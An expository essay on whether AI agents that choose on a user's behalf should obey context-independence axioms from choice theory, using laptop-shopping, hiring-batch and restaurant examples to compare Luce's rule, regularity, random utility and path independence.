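# Should AI agents that choose on a user's behalf obey context-independence axioms?

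## What the axioms require

In choice theory, context-independence axioms require, with varying strictness, that a choice between two options not depend on what else is available. Suppose a shopper tells an AI agent to buy a laptop for travel. The agent finds laptop A, which costs $1,100 and runs for 18 hours on a charge, and laptop B, which costs $800 and runs for 11. It is about to buy B when a third laptop appears on the page, and it buys A instead, although nothing about A or B has changed. Whether the switch is a fault depends on what the third laptop was and on which axiom the agent is expected to satisfy.

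### Menus, choices and probabilities

The *menu* is the set of options available in one choice. Here it is {A, B} before the third laptop appears and {A, B, C} after. If the agent may buy nothing, that option is also on the menu. *Menu dependence* means that the choice between two options changes with what else is on the menu. The shopper here relies on *delegation*, in which the agent makes the choice. Under *assistance*, the agent would give the shopper a shortlist to choose from, and that shortlist would become the shopper's menu.

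A *choice function* c assigns to every menu M the single option c(M) that the agent takes from it. This is enough to describe an agent that always gives the same answer to the same request. Many agents don't, so we describe them with a *choice probability* p(x, M), which is how often the agent takes option x when the menu is M. The probabilities on a menu add up to 1. Im (2024), in lecture slides on Tomasz Strzalecki's book *Stochastic Choice Theory*, interprets p(x, M) as either the fraction of occasions on which one chooser picks x or the fraction of a population that picks x. Both interpretations fit a shopping agent, since we can give it the same request a hundred times or look at its purchases for a hundred different users.

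### Four conditions

*Contraction consistency* applies to choice functions. If the agent picks an option from a large menu, it also picks that option from any smaller menu that contains it:

if x ∈ N ⊆ M and c(M) = x, then c(N) = x.

The condition, which economists also call Sen's property α, reflects the idea that the best option on a long list is also the best on any part of that list that includes it. The shopper's agent broke the condition by taking A from {A, B, C} and B from {A, B}. With finitely many options, an agent that satisfies the condition on every menu behaves exactly as if it had one ranking from best to worst and always took the highest option on offer.

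*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the strictest of the conditions for a chooser with probabilities. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce put it forward in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). The odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu:

p(x, M) / p(y, M) = p(x, N) / p(y, N), for all menus M and N that contain both x and y.

An agent that buys A twice as often as B when those are the only two must also buy A twice as often as B from a page of fifty. Luce proved that, provided every option has some chance on every menu, this holds exactly when each option carries a fixed positive weight v and

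p(x, M) = v(x) / (the sum of v(y) over every y in M).

This formula is Luce's rule. Econometricians use it as the logit model, and machine learning researchers call it softmax. In 1977 Luce described the axiom as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", the phrase that gave *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) its title. The paper also shows that, without the assumption that every option has some chance of being chosen, the chooser first keeps the options that are best by a single preference, then breaks ties among them with fixed weights.

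*Regularity* asks for much less. Adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an option already on the menu:

if x ∈ N ⊆ M, then p(x, M) ≤ p(x, N).

New options may take customers from A and B in any proportion, but they may not leave A with more customers than it had before.

A *random utility model*, finally, describes how the probabilities could arise. Each choice maximises a ranking drawn at random from one fixed distribution, the same for every menu. In symbols, with μ for the distribution,

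p(x, M) = μ(all rankings that place x above every other option in M).

Suppose the ranking "B, then A, then C" comes up half the time, "A, C, B" 30% of the time and "C, A, B" 20% of the time. When the menu is {A, B}, the agent buys each laptop half the time. When C is added, the agent buys A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%, so all of C's share comes from A. "Fixed" in the definition means that the menu determines which options can be picked but does not affect which ranking comes up.

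### How the conditions relate

*Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) shows that Luce's rule implies a random utility model and that a random utility model implies regularity.

The first holds because an urn can reproduce Luce's formula. Suppose the urn contains tickets for each laptop in proportion to its weight v. Someone draws tickets, putting each one back, until every laptop has come up, then ranks the laptops by order of first appearance. This procedure gives one fixed distribution over rankings. The chance that A appears before everything else on a given menu is A's share of the tickets for that menu, as in Luce's formula. Regularity follows from having a fixed distribution over rankings. Every ranking that puts A above both B and C also puts A above B, so A cannot be more likely to be chosen from the long menu than from the short one.

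Neither implication holds in reverse. The three-ranking example above is a random utility model, but adding C changes the odds of A to B from 1:1 to 3:5, which violates Luce's rule. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, make the same point for applied work, that constant odds are a property of the logit model and not of random utility in general.

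With three options in all, regularity and random utility are equivalent, as Im sets out, but with four an agent can satisfy regularity and still violate random utility. Suppose an agent chooses evenly from every pair and from the full set of four. From {A, B, C} it chooses A half the time and B and C a quarter each, and from {A, B, D} it chooses A half the time and B and D a quarter each. It chooses evenly from the other two sets of three. Adding an option never raises the probability of another, so the agent is regular. Yet adding either C or D to {A, B} leaves A at 50%, while adding both cuts A to 25%. No fixed distribution of rankings can produce that. If adding C alone leaves A at 50%, then C never outranks A in the rankings where A beats B, and the same holds for D, so adding both would also have to leave A at 50%.

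For an agent whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, regularity becomes contraction consistency. If A has probability 1 on the large menu, regularity requires it to have probability 1 on any smaller menu that contains it, so the agent picks it there too. The random utility model reduces to a single ranking, and Luce's axiom, in the version without the proviso, also reduces to contraction consistency. The choice among the axioms therefore matters only for agents whose answers vary, or for records that pool many users.

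Agents that first cut a page of results to a few candidates and then pick among those need a further condition. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) treats a chooser who filters the menu and then applies Luce's rule to what is left. The outcome is regular for every set of weights if and only if the filter satisfies Sen's properties α and β. Property β requires that if two options both pass the filter on a small menu, they either both pass or both fail on a larger one. Without property β, A and B could both pass when they are the only options, but adding C could eliminate only B. Some or all of the purchases that used to go to B would then go to A.

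### Three cases from an even split

Suppose from here on that the shopper's agent, choosing between laptops A and B over many runs, buys each half the time. Adding a third laptop can change these shares, depending on what kind of laptop it is. The percentages below are invented to show cases that satisfy some axioms and violate others. With only three options, any pattern of choices that violates regularity also rules out a random utility model.

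| Third laptop | A | B | Third | Odds of A to B | Luce's rule | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | – | 1 : 1 | – | – |
| Clone of B | 50 | 25 | 25 | 2 : 1 | broken | kept |
| Decoy for A | 62 | 36 | 2 | 1.7 : 1 | broken | broken |
| Extreme option | 56 | 28 | 16 | 2 : 1 | broken | broken |
| Extreme option, milder shift | 45 | 30 | 25 | 1.5 : 1 | broken | kept |

A *clone* is an added option that copies or paraphrases one already on the menu. Here a second seller lists laptop B at the same price. The two listings would naturally split the purchases that used to go to B, and A would keep its half. But Luce's rule requires the odds of A to B to stay at 1:1. Since the copy has the same weight as the original, each of the three listings gets a third of all purchases, and A's share falls from a half to a third.

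The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960 with a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, to which he added a recording of the same symphony under another conductor. Later writers replaced the music with a train and buses of different colours. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version with numbers. A traveller who does not care about colour chooses the bus over the train 60% of the time, whatever the bus's colour. When the options are the train and three buses of different colours, the traveller takes the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. The train is then chosen twice as often as any one bus, even though each bus beats it head to head. Under Luce's rule, the train's share would be 2/11, or about 18%.

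The problem gets worse as the number of copies grows. In an example from *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025), the train is worth 1 to the chooser and each bus is worth 0.9. Under the logit rule, the probability of choosing the train falls towards zero as more identical buses are added. The paper's alternative, which draws noise from a bounded range, keeps that probability at a tenth or more, but the train still loses a large share to copies of a worse option.

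Cloning is the limiting case of the *similarity effect*, in which an added option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. Gul and colleagues credit the name to the psychologist Amos Tversky. Modellers have mostly dealt with it by splitting the choice into two stages. In the nested logit, which *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) derives from axioms, the chooser applies Luce's rule first to groups of options (bus or train) and then within the chosen group. Theorists still use the objection to motivate new models, including the one in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026). Deciding which options count as copies remains hard. Gul and colleagues argue that this depends on the chooser, not the objects, since a red bus and a yellow bus are different things to a traveller who cares about colour. An agent buying for someone else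 would have to know which differences that person cares about before it could tell a clone from a real alternative.

A *decoy* is an added option that is worse than one existing option, the *target*, in every respect, but at least as good as the other, the *competitor*, in some respect. Suppose the decoy is a laptop that costs $1,200 and has a 16-hour battery. It costs more than A, the target, and has a shorter battery life. It also costs more than B, the competitor, but its battery lasts longer. The *attraction effect* occurs when adding a decoy makes the target more likely to be chosen. If the decoy takes 2% of purchases, Luce's rule would leave A and B with 49% each, and regularity would allow A at most 50%. In the table, A rises from 50% to 62%, which breaches both conditions. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) point out in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* that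 every breach of regularity also breaches Luce's condition, while the clone case shows that the reverse does not hold.

Rath and colleagues also distinguish two tests for whether an option is a decoy. One compares the options attribute by attribute, as above. The other looks at choices between pairs of options. Choosers should nearly always take the target over the decoy, and split roughly evenly between the competitor and the decoy. The two tests can give different results. If people judge rectangles by area, and the target and competitor both measure 50 units, a decoy of 40 loses to both, even if it is wider than the competitor. Similarly, an agent that combines price and battery life into a single score may rank the $1,200 laptop clearly below B as well as A, so the laptop would be a decoy by the first test but not the second.

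The last case adds an extreme option, say a laptop at $1,500 that runs for 24 hours. Nothing on the menu dominates it. But A used to be the expensive one with the long battery life, and now it sits in the middle. The *compromise effect* is the gain an option makes when an added extreme option turns it into the middle one. If A goes from 50% to 56%, as in the fourth row of the table, that breaks regularity just as the decoy did. (People show both effects: in the classic experiments that Im lists, a decoy raised an option's share by 9.2% and an extreme alternative raised it by 17.5%.)

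A can also gain only relative to B, as in the bottom row, where A's share falls to 45% but B's falls further. A random utility model can reproduce that, but only with an odd distribution of tastes. Of the new laptop's 25% share, 20 percentage points have to come from B. Those buyers' favourite would be the most expensive laptop, which has the longest battery life, but without it they would choose the cheapest, which has the shortest. So regularity allows some choice patterns that ought to raise suspicion.

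### Why regularity is the better minimum

The clone example is reason enough not to impose Luce's rule on every agent that chooses for a user. An agent that followed the rule would spend more of its user's money on a product if it had more listings. The rule in its original form also gives every option some positive probability, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call unduly restrictive because it may permit the choice of dominated options. Under that requirement, the agent would occasionally buy the $1,200 decoy.

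A different reason concerns agents that serve many people. Suppose a thousand users each have a fixed ranking of the laptop listings, and the agent buys each user the available listing they rank highest. Five hundred users rank A first. The other 500 rank both sellers' listings of B above A, with 250 preferring the first seller's and 250 the second's. When only A and the first seller's B are listed, the agent buys 500 of each. When the second seller's B is added, it buys 500 of A and 250 of B from each seller. The pooled record breaks Luce's rule, although every user is consistent and always gets the available listing they like best.

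A mixed group's combined choices can violate Luce's rule even if every member obeys it. Suppose half the users follow the rule with weights of 8 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C, and the other half with weights of 1, 8 and 8. When the menu is {A, B}, the group splits evenly. When C is added, A gets about 43% and B about 29%, so the group's odds of choosing A over B rise from even to about 3:2, although each user's own odds stay the same.

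A group of users who each have a fixed ranking can never break regularity. When an option joins the menu, each user either keeps their choice or moves to the new option, so nobody moves from B to A. The count for A can therefore fall or stay level but cannot rise, whatever the number and proportions of rankings in the group. As Hess and colleagues put it, irregularity in a population means that some individuals at some moments fail to maximise utility. A mixture of tastes could explain a shift in odds in an agent's purchase log, but not a rise in A's share when an option is added.

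The argument requires the same mix of users on both menus. If a shop shows the page with three laptops mainly to people who have searched for long battery life, the agent will choose A more often on that page without being inconsistent, so a test has to assign menus at random. The argument also assumes fixed rankings, but a new listing can sometimes give the agent a reason to revise its opinion of the old ones. Under these two conditions, a faithful agent can satisfy regularity for any set of users, but for some sets of users it cannot satisfy Luce's rule.

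Regularity is only a weak minimum requirement, though. An agent that picks uniformly at random satisfies both regularity and Luce's rule. An agent that always buys the most expensive item on the page does too, if we drop the condition that every option has some chance of being chosen. The axioms don't require the choices to be good for the user.

A random utility model also doesn't guarantee much order in the choices. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) observes that many decision theorists seem to regard any such model as the behaviour of a rational individual, and objects that it can violate even the weakest probabilistic form of transitivity. Suppose an agent uses the rankings "A, B, C", "B, C, A" and "C, A, B" a third of the time each. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. This pattern is harmless as a record of three groups of users, but it would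 be strange behaviour for one agent buying for one person.

### Conditions that resemble these

The notation above doesn't include the order in which a page lists the options, so {A, B, C} is the same menu whichever laptop comes first. A *position effect* is a change in choice caused by where an option is listed, with the menu unchanged. An agent can have strong position effects and still satisfy all four conditions once its choices are averaged over orders. Adding a laptop at the top of the page also pushes the others down, so if A is then chosen more often, the cause could be the new laptop or A's new position. Shuffling the order on both menus and comparing the averages separates these two causes.

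Two other well-known axioms have similar names but a different subject. Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, from voting theory, applies to rules that combine many voters' rankings into one collective ranking. It requires that the collective order of two candidates depend only on how the voters order those two. The independence axiom for lotteries, part of expected utility theory, requires that a preference for one gamble over another stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble.

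## The case for holding a delegate to the axioms

A user who delegates a purchase usually sees one menu and one choice. Nobody can check the agent on every menu it might meet, since just ten laptops make 1,013 menus of two or more. If the agent satisfies contraction consistency, its choices on a few menus determine its choices on all the others, so the user has something definite to check. This makes the condition desirable even if no seller tries to exploit the agent.

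### One ranking behind every choice

An example with three laptops shows why an agent that satisfies contraction consistency behaves as if it had a single ranking. Suppose the agent buys A when A, B and C are all on the page. Contraction consistency then requires it to buy A from {A, B} and from {A, C}, so only its choice from {B, C} is open. All its choices fit the ranking "A, B, C" if it buys B there, or "A, C, B" if it buys C. The same reasoning applies to an agent that starts by buying B or C, so there are six consistent patterns, one for each ranking. Conversely, an agent that follows a single ranking satisfies contraction consistency, because the top-ranked laptop stays on top when others leave the page.

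Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, count 24 ways of choosing one option from every menu when there are three options in all, and 18 of them fit no ranking. For longer lists, their proof builds a ranking by repeatedly removing the option the agent chooses. The agent's choice from the full list ranks first, its choice from the remainder ranks second, and so on. Suppose x is the highest-ranked option on some menu. Everything else on that menu was still available when the agent picked x for the ranking, so contraction consistency requires it to pick x from the menu too. With ten laptops, nine choices are enough to determine what a consistent agent would choose from all 1,013 menus.

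The agent can satisfy the condition without storing a ranking or even looking for the best option. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. This employer also satisfies the condition, because the choices fit a ranking that puts the acceptable candidates first, in alphabetical order. An acceptable Aaronson therefore always ranks above a brilliant Zhou.

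Economists often state the requirement as the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. If the agent ever picks x from a menu that contains y, it never picks y from a menu that contains x. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) point out in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that this axiom is equivalent to contraction consistency when the agent picks one option at a time. If an agent picked x from one menu containing both options and y from another, contraction consistency would require it to pick both from {x, y}.

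The two requirements differ for an agent that returns a shortlist. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) sets out the classic results. Amartya Sen proved in 1971 that a preference relation can explain all the shortlists exactly when they satisfy contraction consistency and an expansion condition, under which an option shortlisted from each of two menus is also shortlisted from the two combined. That relation may leave some pairs of options unranked. The weak axiom is stronger, since Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that it holds exactly when a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, explains the shortlists.

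### Long lists and batches

Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues (2026) report in *Deal With It* that language models cannot reliably rank hundreds of documents in a single call. Search systems therefore split the documents into groups, have the model rank each group, and compare the top documents from each. An agent with several hundred job applications faces the same problem. The employer would presumably want the same applicant to win however the agent divides the applications.

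Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several axiomatic treatments of this property. An agent's choices are *path independent* if, for any division of a menu M into two parts M₁ and M₂,

c(M) = c({c(M₁), c(M₂)}).

An agent with a single ranking satisfies path independence, because the best candidate overall wins their own batch and then the final. The solutions to *Problem Set 3*, on Ariel Rubinstein's website, prove that only such agents satisfy it. Suppose the agent picks x from M, and let N be any smaller menu drawn from M that contains x. If M is divided into N and the remainder, path independence implies that x wins one of the two parts. Since x isn't in the remainder, it wins N, as contraction consistency requires.

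An example with six invented job candidates shows what goes wrong without the property. The agent considers each candidate's years of experience and test mark out of 100. It converts each figure to a percentage of the best in the batch for that criterion, then adds the two percentages. This makes the agent menu-dependent, even though grading candidates against each other sounds reasonable.

| Candidate | Years | Test | Score, all six together | Score, first cut | Score, second cut |
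|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 10 | 60 | 117 | 117 | 167 |
| Boris | 6 | 90 | 130 | 130 | 160 |
| Chen | 20 | 20 | 122 | 122 | 129 |
| Dana | 5 | 75 | 108 | 163 | 133 |
| Emil | 4 | 70 | 98 | 143 | 120 |
| Farah | 8 | 45 | 90 | 160 | 104 |

The first split puts Amara, Boris and Chen in one batch and the other three in the second. Boris and Dana win their batches, and Boris, who is better than Dana on both criteria, gets the job. The second split swaps Chen and Dana. Now Amara and Chen win their batches, and Amara wins the final by 150 points to 133.

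Chen's 20 years of experience cause the change. Amara's four-year lead over Boris is worth 20 points in a batch with Chen and 40 in a batch without Chen, while Boris's lead on the test is worth 33 points either way. The six files can be divided into two batches of three in ten ways. Amara wins under nine of them, but Boris wins under the tenth and when the agent reads all six files together. If an employer asked which of the two the agent considered better, the answer would depend on how somebody had sorted the files.

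Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) raise the same concern about firms that choose among contracts. If a firm's choices are not path independent, the result can depend on the order in which it reviews the offers. The firm may then regret rejecting some, and whoever sets the order can show favouritism.

Path independence also applies to shortlists, where the agent shortlists options from each batch, pools them and chooses again from the pool. *Sequential choice functions and stability problems* (2024) gives the most common example, an agent that takes the best q options by one ranking. Such an agent still needs a sensible batching procedure, because path independence holds only if every batch may send forward as many options as the final shortlist needs. Clavié and colleagues work out what happens when batches may send fewer. Suppose a search system wants the ten best of a hundred documents,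 reads them in five groups of twenty, and keeps four from each. If the ten best are all in the first group, even a perfectly consistent model loses six of them. Search systems that group consecutive results run this risk, since the first-stage search tends to put good documents near the top. In Clavié and colleagues' tests with Gemini 3 Flash, such grouping scored 2.7 points lower, on a 100-point measure of ranking quality, than distributing the documents among the groups in turn.

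Path independence is much harder to satisfy for agents whose answers vary. An agent that picks at random with equal chances from A, B and C together picks C a third of the time. If it first chooses between A and B and then compares the winner with C, it picks C half the time. This agent obeys Luce's rule, but its choices still depend on how the options are batched. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2018), who study cases where an observer sees only average choices, note that full path independence is incompatible with continuous choice and show that a weaker, partial version leads to Luce's rule. An agent that follows a random utility model can avoid the problem in practice by drawing one ranking at the start of a request and using it for every batch. Separate calls to a model, each with its own randomness, don't keep the same ranking across batches.

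### Checking the agent's ranking against the user's

If an agent follows a ranking, the user can ask whether it is the right one. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) studies when the agent's recommendations alone are enough to answer that question. The paper allows for the agent misreading the menu, which makes the question harder to answer. In its example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization, but the agent has a broader idea of what counts as economics and recommends a paper from the *Annual Review of Political Science*.

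In the model, the agent turns each menu S into a reading I(S), which may omit options that are on offer and include others that are not. It then recommends the option in I(S) that comes highest in its own fixed ranking. The user sees the menu and the recommendation but neither the reading nor the ranking. Kops and Tsakas make one assumption about the reading, which they call *monotonicity*:

if S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T).

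An option that the agent reads as available on a short menu must still be in its reading when the menu grows.

This is enough to infer part of an agent's ranking when its choice switches. The shopper's agent bought B from {A, B} and A from {A, B, C}. Since B was in its reading of the short menu, B was also in its reading of the long one, yet the agent chose A. It must therefore rank A above B. The condition *no shifted cycles* requires that such inferences never form a circle. Kops and Tsakas prove that recommendations satisfy it exactly when some ranking and some monotonic reading could have produced them.

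The shopper's case alone does not violate the condition, because the agent may rank A first and have overlooked it on the short menu. But suppose the agent also buys A when A is the only laptop on the page. Then A is in its reading of {A}, and so in its reading of {A, B}. The agent can then have chosen B from {A, B} only if it ranks B above A, which contradicts its ranking A first. Misreading can therefore excuse the switch only if the agent, shown A alone, would return something other than A.

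A user might hope that enough good recommendations would prove that the agent shares the user's ranking. Kops and Tsakas show that they need not. Suppose the user ranks the laptops A, B, C, and the agent makes these recommendations:

| Menu | {A} | {B} | {C} | {A, B} | {A, C} | {B, C} | {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | A | B | B | A | A | B | A |

On every menu with more than one option, the agent recommends the user's favourite. Its only odd recommendation is B when C is alone on the page, and the user prefers B to C anyway. From these recommendations, we can infer that the agent ranks A above B, but not where it ranks C. It might rank C last, as the user does, or it might rank C first but fail to read C's listing. If it ranks C first, an update that fixed the reading would make the agent buy C, the user's least favourite, whenever C was on the page.

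*Double monotonicity* closes this gap. It requires that I(S) ⊆ I(T) exactly when S ⊆ T. The agent in the table violates it because it reads {C} as {B}. When double monotonicity holds, the user can recover the agent's full ranking and its reading of every menu from its recommendations, and can then compare that ranking with their own. But the assumption is very strong. Kops and Tsakas prove that the only misreading it allows is a relabelling, in which the agent consistently mistakes each option for another. Such an agent can have exactly the user's ranking and still recommend options that are not on the menu. In their example with three options, where the agent takes x for y, y for z and z for x, this happens in four of the seven recommendations.

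*Groundedness* requires the agent always to pick something from the menu. Together with ordinary monotonicity, it implies the weak axiom. A grounded agent shown x alone picks x, so x is in its reading of that menu and, by monotonicity, of every menu that contains x. The agent therefore never overlooks an option, and it chooses the highest-ranked one on the menu. With groundedness alone, any pattern of choices from the menu fits some ranking and some reading, so we can infer nothing about the ranking from the choices.

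For a shopping agent, groundedness is easy to enforce, since the shop's software can reject an order for a product that isn't listed. Monotonicity is more doubtful. Clavié and colleagues note that models can perform worse as their input gets longer, and an agent that notices laptop A on a page of three but loses track of it on a page of fifty violates monotonicity. The theorems also cover only agents that always give the same answer. Still, they give the best reason to care about consistency in a delegate, which is that when an agent violates the weak axiom, the user can't tell whether it ranked the options badly or misread them.

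### Consistent but wrong

An agent that always buys the most expensive laptop satisfies both path independence and groundedness, because it follows a ranking by price. It is still useless to a shopper on a budget. Economists make the same point about people. Osborne and Rubinstein observe that someone who always chooses the greatest pain counts as rational in the formal sense, and Rubinstein and Salant describe a person who behaves consistently while minimising their own happiness.

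An agent that consistently ranks options by price is easy to catch, because a few purchases would expose the ranking and the user could then correct or replace the agent. An agent with no ranking is harder to diagnose. But the inconsistent agent is still the better choice, because it may serve the user better in the meantime if it usually buys something suitable and only occasionally switches for no reason.

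Researchers who study hiring test the two qualities separately. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman and Shen (2026) built sets of resumes in which one candidate was better qualified by construction, and found that many language models could not consistently select the better one. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) has the model score each resume on its own and compares the scores afterwards. No other applicant can influence a score, so menu dependence cannot arise. The researchers still have to measure whether the stronger candidate gets the higher score, and whether the verdict changes when only the presentation does.

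A shopping agent never sees what its user wants. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) treats the relationship as a principal–agent problem, in which the agent works from prompts, past behaviour and demographic information, and its developers' design choices may pull it away from the user's interests. The paper discusses whether the agent is rational separately from whether it is aligned with its user. An agent asked for "a good laptop for travel" can rank the options consistently but give battery life twice the weight the user would.

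### Is rational choice the wrong norm for an assistant?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a deeper objection, to the whole practice of modelling people as maximisers of a utility function and building AI systems to maximise it for them. They argue that an assistant should instead meet the standards for its role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

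Part of their argument is that rationality does not require a complete ranking. The best-known argument that it does relies on money pumps, sequences of trades that leave an incoherent agent poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences can escape them by never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. They also argue that coherence tells us little, since even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function, and that the theory cannot say which preferences are acceptable in the first place. (Sen's separate attack on internal consistency turns on norms such as not taking the largest slice of cake.)

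Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' most damaging point for a delegate is that it would rank options the user is unsure how to rank. Some choices involve values that people cannot put on one scale, and a person may have no preference between two careers without regarding them as equally good. By the theorem above, an agent that must consistently pick one option from every menu has a complete ranking. It will therefore favour one career over the other every time, although the user does not. They suggest that a good assistant recognises that the choice is hard, helps the person make an informed decision, and stays neutral about which option is best.

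The best reply is that buying a laptop for a stated purpose is as narrow a task as buying groceries or planning travel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept in the same paper that people doing such tasks often know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, and that a complete ranking is then a reasonable model of what they want. Their own proposal for general-purpose systems has preferences that are complete within each context, with gaps only across contexts. The axioms compare menus within the single task of buying a laptop, so they don't require the agent to rank laptops against careers.

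For harder choices, the agent can return a shortlist, and then the axioms no longer require a complete ranking. *On the existence of stable contract systems* (2025) notes that choosing every option that no other option on the menu beats is path independent, even if the underlying order leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose a shopper wants a low price and a long battery life but hasn't said how to trade them off. Given laptops A and B, the agent returns both. Adding the $1,200 decoy changes nothing, since A is cheaper and lasts longer. Adding the $1,500 laptop with a 24-hour battery puts it on the shortlist alongside A and B.

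This agent does violate the weak axiom as it applies to shortlists. From B and the decoy alone, it returns both, because the decoy's battery lasts longer. Once A is on the menu, it keeps B but drops the decoy. The shopper would want this, so an assistant should have to satisfy contraction consistency and path independence, but not the weak axiom.

The rest of the objection shows that the axioms are not enough, which their defenders can accept. The axioms cannot supply the ranking, or partial ranking, so a theory of the good assistant has to. But the ideal of a good assistant gives an agent no reason to switch from B to A because of a laptop that provides no new information and that the user would never buy.

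A difficult case is the user who insists on full delegation but has no view on the trade-off. A fixed ranking would steer every such user the same way. For each request, the agent could instead randomly draw a ranking compatible with what the user has said and choose the top option. This is a random utility model, so adding a decoy can never make the agent more likely to choose any existing option. That seems acceptable for buying a laptop, but the agent should hand a choice of career back to the user.

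## When the options on offer carry information

An agent can have a good reason to switch from laptop B to laptop A when a third laptop appears, because the new listing may be evidence about the other two. The standard example comes from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant is offered salmon or steak and orders salmon. The waiter then says the kitchen also has frog legs. The diner doesn't want frog legs but changes the order to steak. The two orders violate contraction consistency, since the diner chooses steak from the longer menu but not from the shorter one.

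Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) explain the diner's reasoning in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. The diner prefers a good restaurant's steak to fish, but doubts that a mediocre restaurant can cook steak well, and knows from experience that only good restaurants serve frog legs.

### The diner's arithmetic

Suppose half of all restaurants like this one are good. Good ones offer frog legs with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.1. Steak is worth 10 to the diner in a good restaurant and 2 in a bad one, while salmon is worth 5 in either. Bayes' rule, which turns a prior probability into a new one in the light of evidence, gives

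P(good, given frog legs) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 8/9,

P(good, given no frog legs) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 2/11.

If P is the probability that the restaurant is good, steak is worth 2 + 8P on average. That comes to about 9.1 with frog legs on the menu and about 3.5 without them. Salmon is worth 5, so the diner should order steak when frog legs are on the menu and salmon when they are not.

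Before seeing the menu, the diner values steak at 6 and prefers it to salmon. The diner orders salmon at first only because the menu has no frog legs, which is a bad sign. Anyone who treats an option's presence as good news must treat its absence as bad news, because the beliefs a person might end up with must average to the prior. Here, 45% of restaurants offer frog legs, and 0.45 × 8/9 + 0.55 × 2/11 = 0.5. If a shopping agent raises its estimate of laptop A whenever the page lists a third laptop, whatever that laptop is, but doesn't lower it when there is no third laptop, the agent cannot be learning from the page.

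Bhattacharyya and colleagues reconcile the diner's choices with the axioms by redescribing the options. They treat ordering steak as accepting an uncertain prospect, which differs between the two menus. A single ranking then explains both choices, with "steak that is probably good" first, salmon second and "steak that is probably bad" third.

Redescription can excuse any inconsistency. If steak counts as a new option on every menu, no two choices ever involve the same options, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that violating a consistency condition then becomes logically impossible. An agent that switches laptops at random could use the same defence. The defence is useful only if it names a belief that changed and someone can check whether the menu was evidence for that change.

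### An invitation that changes its meaning

In 1993 Amartya Sen gave an example in which the added option makes an existing one less attractive. A man invites a woman he met a few hours earlier to have coffee with him, and she accepts. He then adds that they could also smoke marijuana together, and she declines both offers and goes home. The second offer reverses her choice between coffee and going home, although the coffee is the same, because she cares what sort of person she has coffee with and has learned something about him from the offer.

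If the man withdrew the second offer, she would presumably still go home. The menu would again be coffee or home, but she would not forget what she had learned. Her choice therefore depends on what she has seen as well as what is available now, and a choice function defined only on the current menu does not capture this dependence.

A shopping agent could reason as she does. Suppose the seller of laptop B also lists a $300 laptop with a claimed battery life of 60 hours. The agent should conclude that this seller's specifications are unreliable, and may then prefer laptop A, which another shop sells. It should keep avoiding B even after the seller deletes the listing.

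Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate both examples from cases where the chooser's *criteria* depend on the menu. The diner wants good food and the woman wants decent company, and we can describe either aim without mentioning a menu. The menu matters to them only because they lack information. A guest who won't take the last apple from a bowl does have criteria that depend on the menu, since full information about the apple would not change the guest's mind.

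### What a range of products reveals

Shoppers may use a range of products to learn about their own needs, much as the diner uses the menu to learn about a restaurant. Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, argues that a fully rational consumer who does this can favour the middle option. According to the summary in *Extending Compromise Effect Models*, the argument assumes that people are unsure how much they value a particular attribute level but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's.

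A shopper may not know whether 11 hours of battery life is enough, but may know that they travel slightly less than most laptop buyers. A simple rule is to buy the laptop whose battery life ranks among those on sale where the shopper's amount of travel ranks among buyers. With only A (18 hours) and B (11 hours) on sale, shoppers in the lower half buy B and those in the upper half buy A. When the $1,500 laptop with 24 hours is added, the bottom third buy B, the middle third buy A and the top third buy the new one. A shopper at the 40th percentile therefore switches from B to A.

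This rule can even break regularity. Suppose an agent's users are spread evenly between the 30th and 70th percentiles, because people with ordinary needs are the ones who delegate. Half of them get A from the menu of two, but 83% get A from the menu of three, where it goes to everyone between the 33rd and 67th percentiles. The users' needs haven't changed, and each user is sensibly using the range as a guide to them.

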